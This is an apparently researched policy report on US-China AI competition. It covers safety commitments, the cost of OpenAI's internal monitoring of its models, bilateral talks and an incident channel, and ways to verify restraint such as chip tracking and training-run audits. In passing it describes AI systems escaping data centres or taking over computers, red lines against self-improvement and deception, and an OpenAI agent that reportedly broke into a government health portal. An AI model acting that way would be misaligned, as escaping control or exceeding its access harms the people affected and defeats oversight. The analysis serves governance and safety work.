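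Voluntary commitments in China come closer to addressing the risk of losing control. In May 2024 Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined Western companies in promising to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangerous behaviour and set up safety teams. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

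At the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks for managing the most serious risks, and none was Chinese. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D for safety that winter, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI. But two American companies, Meta and xAI, also got a D, so the gap between the best and worst American companies was about as large as the gap between the leading American and Chinese companies. These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and a Chinese company might do more testing than it publishes.

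Kimi K3's weak safeguards suggest that at least one leading Chinese developer still took less care in 2026. That would fit the race models, in which a follower gives up precautions to catch up. It could also be because a company with fewer chips and less money has less to spend on safety, or because AI models months behind the frontier may need fewer precautions. No Chinese developer appears to have announced a pause like OpenAI's. This doesn't show that China would refuse to match an American pause, because OpenAI's lasted only days or weeks and its American competitors kept working.

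### What caution costs

The race models are based on the assumption that caution slows developers down, and OpenAI has published an estimate of how much extra computing power one precaution uses. A new system inspects what OpenAI's models are doing and passes worrying activity on to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

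This is much more than Alexander's estimate that safety laws would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, but the laws he had in mind mostly require companies to publish their policies, protect whistleblowers and test for a few extreme dangers. He based the cost of testing on METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits whose annual budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million. OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, is voluntary and covers day-to-day work inside the company.

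Even 20 per cent would take up only a small part of the American lead in computing power. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If every tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, the delays are:

| Extra computing cost | A tenfold advantage becomes | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 9.8 times | About 3 to 6 days |
| 20 per cent | 8.3 times | About 1 to 2 months |

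The second row overstates the cost of monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its computing. So Alexander's conclusion that modest safety rules wouldn't make the US lose the race holds up well, even if the real cost is several times his estimate.

His calculation is less useful for precautions that take time. A developer can buy more chips to make up for the computing power that monitoring uses, but it can't recover the weeks it spends waiting for a test result or a secure data centre. OpenAI lost more time by pausing training for 25 days than it would have from the 2 per cent in Alexander's estimate. The company also says that moving its research to more secure systems caused "significant costs and delays", but it hasn't said how large they were.

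The companies also chose these measures themselves, and probably chose ones they could adopt without much difficulty. The precautions needed for superintelligence might be far more demanding. Anthropic says its current protections came at a reasonable cost, but that one company may be unable to provide later ones alone. A government therefore can't use the 20 per cent figure to estimate how much of its lead it would lose by requiring enough safety to keep control of a superintelligence.

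Some precautions may help a country stay ahead. Alexander notes that the security measures that keep an AI system from hacking out of a data centre also keep Chinese spies from getting in. Tracking the location of chips would help to enforce a future pause and make smuggling harder. He adds that if safety rules prevented a serious accident, they might also prevent a panic that led to much harsher regulation.

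### Why it is hard to say which rival mattered

Even if China were far behind, American companies would still compete with each other for customers, researchers and investors, and each would want to release its best model before the others did. Anthropic might have dropped its pledge even if no Chinese company could build a frontier model. Politicians would also have reasons to oppose regulation, such as wanting economic growth before an election.

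The reasons companies give for their actions are also unreliable, and not only when they cite China to get lighter regulation. A company that breaks a promise may blame careless competitors because that is less embarrassing than admitting the promise was too expensive to keep. A company might also cite safety when it delays a model that isn't ready to sell, or when it pauses research because it fears lawsuits.

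The timing of decisions could help separate these causes. If China were the main pressure, American companies should become less careful after a strong Chinese release and more careful when their lead grows. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and OpenAI became more careful in August. But the attack on Hugging Face also happened in July and probably affected OpenAI much more than Kimi K3 did.

Anthropic welcomes laws in California and New York that bind only American developers. Such laws protect these developers from being undercut by each other but not by Chinese companies. Anthropic's support suggests that it doesn't consider Chinese competition a reason to refuse modest requirements, though it might oppose a law that forced it to stop development for six months.

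Most of this evidence is about companies, but the claim is about governments. So far the US government has asked American developers only for voluntary promises. If it made them all slow down together, any remaining pressure to end the slowdown early would come mostly from China or from investors.

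## Talks between the two governments and whether restraint can be checked

A government that wanted to slow down its AI companies would find it easier if its rival did the same. Washington and Beijing have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, but neither has publicly promised to build less or to build more slowly. They don't appear to have signed any joint text on AI. Most of the record consists of each government's own summaries, which differ in places, and officials' later remarks to reporters.

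| Date | Occasion | Form of the record | What it commits the two sides to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Expert talks in Geneva | Separate summaries | Nothing |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | The same point in both summaries | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A Chinese statement and an American official's remarks | Talks on AI |
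| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington | Almost identical passages in separate lists | Another round of talks and an incident channel |
| 10 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent's speech | One official's expectations | Nothing new |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | One official's account of an oral agreement | Humans in military decisions, if the account is right |

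### The first talks

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation included economic planners, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Washington also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

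The dialogue then lapsed. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for its revival, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, link the failure in Geneva to who attended, and want senior officials to bring real technical experts next time. The change of president and the dispute over chips probably mattered at least as much.

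In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed, according to both governments, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, because there is no public sign that either wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Neither government can check the other's command system, and a president could order a launch because an AI system reported an incoming attack and still technically keep the agreement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

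### Two accounts of the 2026 summits

After the Beijing summit in May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed aircraft, beef and rare earths but did not mention AI. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

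Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had already told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments would benefit from this whoever wins the race. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so terrorists can download them. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-source policy and export controls out of the talks. That would make agreement easier, but any such protocol would then fail to cover models that anyone can download.

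*US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" because it was in the lead. This fits the models in which a leader can be more cautious than a follower, though Bessent offered only to talk.

In September both governments put AI into their lists of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together:

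| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

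The passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording and let each side choose its own name for the technology. Readers of the American text could think the two powers are discussing machines beyond human ability. The Chinese text suggests a broader subject, which fits the Trump administration's own definition of SI. Neither passage mentions loss of control, a pause or any limit on development.

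The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using its own.

Trump had ruled out restraint before the summit began. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That is closer to what a government worried about losing control would say, but Xi did not propose giving anything up either.

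After Dario Amodei called for a slower pace earlier that month, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. This mutual suspicion leaves little of the trust that a joint pause would need.

### What an incident channel can do

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. The two governments have not said which incidents it covers or what each would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo would also include an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other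 country. He told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office rather than to the federal officials who would have to warn Beijing.

A warning could prevent the confusion in RAND's exercise, where players didn't know whether China or an escaped AI had attacked Los Angeles. But a guilty government could also claim that its AI had escaped. Suppose Washington considers the two explanations equally likely, and Beijing would call to blame an escaped AI 90 per cent of the time if this were true and 60 per cent of the time if it had attacked deliberately. The call would lower the probability of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 40 per cent.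 If Beijing also sent technical records that a guilty government could fake only 10 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 6 per cent. Sharing evidence would therefore make the channel more useful, but might reveal how a country's best models work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

A call in a crisis also helps only if the other side answers. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two countries' consultations about military encounters at sea. Those consultations have continued since 1998, although Beijing cancelled a round in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House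 visited Taiwan.

Like the nuclear hotline, even a channel that worked perfectly would not stop either country from building a more dangerous system. It would also leave out third countries such as Australia, which said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

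### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A better test could help a Chinese company notice that its model was dangerous, which would also make Americans safer. But exchanging tests doesn't oblige anyone to run them or to hold back a model that fails.

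Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, just after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

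Bessent described the agreement in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. These are different promises. If a general orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, that breaks the first promise but not the last. Without a written text, each government can later say that it agreed to the weakest version.

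Even the strictest version would not limit the race to superintelligence, because it concerns how armed forces use AI, not what companies develop. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead. The agreement might still help prevent the slow handover of military decisions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But a rule that someone must approve each decision would do little if that person approved everything.

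According to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But during the same visit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. He may want national rules but not international ones, which would allow talks to continue but rule out most forms of a joint pause.

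By late November neither government appeared to have published an account of the round of talks due that month. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What scientists from both sides have asked for

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. They have issued several joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

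- In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These include copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers.
- In Venice that September they warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity. They asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and to pay for research on verification.
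- In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that countries could verify, and for developers to demonstrate safety before deployment.

The statements are not binding, and scientists who attend such meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues. But the statements show that people in both countries can describe the danger in the same words. Some of the Chinese signatories also have influence at home. Xi wrote a personal letter to Yao in 2024, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026.

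The red line on self-improvement forbids AI systems from improving themselves without human approval. In an intelligence recursion, however, a developer might approve every step for fear of falling behind. To prevent a race, governments would also have to limit what people may approve.

Some American politicians want such a limit. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. But an American law would not bind China, and few members of Congress would vote to stop without some way to check that China had stopped too.

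### How one country could check another

The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 over the same question of whether restraint could be checked. AI is in some ways easier to inspect than a nuclear weapons programme, because developers currently need huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. It is harder in other ways, because a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and the same chips can train a medical model or a superintelligence.

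*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ways to detect secret data centres and forbidden training runs. Some need no permission from the country under suspicion, some need access to its buildings, and others need special features in the chips. The main options are:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres, checked by satellite | Large sites missing from the list | What the chips are doing; many small sites | Satellites do, but no agreement to declare sites |
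| Chip tracking | Chips that leave their registered location | Older, smuggled or secretly made chips | Partly, as optional software; no shared register |
| On-site inspections | Extra chips or altered equipment at known sites | Secret sites | For nuclear and chemical plants, not for AI |
| Monitoring of training runs | Runs above an agreed size | Runs on unregistered chips; disguised training | As research designs |
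| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Small teams; staff too frightened to speak | Some legal protection in the United States, very little in China |

Satellite images can reveal a large AI data centre by its power supply and cooling equipment. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Analysts already use these images to estimate the size of data centres, but they can't tell from them whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

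Chip tracking can show whether a known chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a secret digital signature, and the delay is used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the computer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a message from Singapore and the chip's reply take no more than 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. A smuggler who extracted the signature from the chip could fake the reply.

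Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in late 2025, but Beijing is unlikely to trust it. Chinese regulators had summoned the company that July over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. An agreement would need devices that engineers from both countries could examine, and it would have to cover Chinese factories as well as American designs. Smuggled chips are another problem, because nobody knows exactly how many there are or who has them.

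To learn what registered chips are doing, inspectors could use a method that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works in three steps:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the log really produces the saved weights.

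Inspectors could detect a forbidden run without examining every chip. If the run used one in every hundred registered chips, and each of those kept a record of it, a random sample of 300 registered chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that was used. But the sample would miss a project that ran entirely on unregistered chips.

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of monitoring harder. It largely consists of running a model and scoring its answers, so from outside it can look much like serving customers. An agreement to prevent an intelligence recursion would also have to cover how developers use finished models, because AI systems could do AI research without any single training run being unusually large. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that future chips might need a licence that lets them run only approved code.

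Inspectors have looked inside sensitive sites before. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year, although these stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Both the United States and China let international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from past security agreements, suggests that inspectors might need access to data centres and code. That would reveal much more than counting missiles does. Ideally, inspectors would confirm only that a project had stopped, because knowing how far it had got could prompt the other country to speed up its own.

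People who work on a secret project can reveal what technical monitoring misses. If 500 people knew about a project and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 92 per cent. If each person were a tenth as likely to report it, perhaps because the penalty was a long prison sentence, the chance would be 22 per cent. American employees have publicly criticised their companies, and one Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence. Chinese employees would take a much greater risk by speaking out, so Beijing would learn more than Washington from this method alone.

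Governments could combine six largely independent layers of verification, which Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe in a 2025 RAND paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The layers rely on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, all six together would miss fewer than 2 per cent. But a hidden stock of chips could defeat several layers at once, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack. If the two governments decided tomorrow to stop, they could check each other's largest sites by satellite but could verify little of what happened inside.

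*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a verified agreement might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, because the United States could then slow down alone. American laboratories are not yet that secure.

### If better algorithms need fewer chips

Most of these methods are useful only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. In a 2024 study, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, work that requires 100,000 chips today would require 1,000 in about four and a half years, though the study's plausible range for the halving time gives anything from about three to eight years. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary building, where a satellite would probably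 not detect them.

Inspectors could lower the limits as algorithms improved. A draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same eight-month rate, it would be more than eight years before work that now needs 100,000 chips could be done below that limit. But a limit that low would cover thousands of universities and ordinary businesses, so monitoring would be expensive and intrusive. Governments that saw little danger would be reluctant to accept it.

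MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Such research leaves few physical traces, so checking compliance would depend mostly on interviews and whistleblowers. Monitoring chips would help somewhat, since researchers usually need large experiments to tell whether an idea works. With fewer experiments, algorithms would probably improve more slowly than the eight-month rate.

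Hardware would still matter even if algorithms became more efficient. A secret laboratory with 1,000 chips might train a dangerous model, but it could not run as many copies as a company with 100,000. With fewer copies doing research, the laboratory could not get ahead of everyone else as quickly. Having few chips offers less protection against loss of control, because a system that escaped might take over computers elsewhere.
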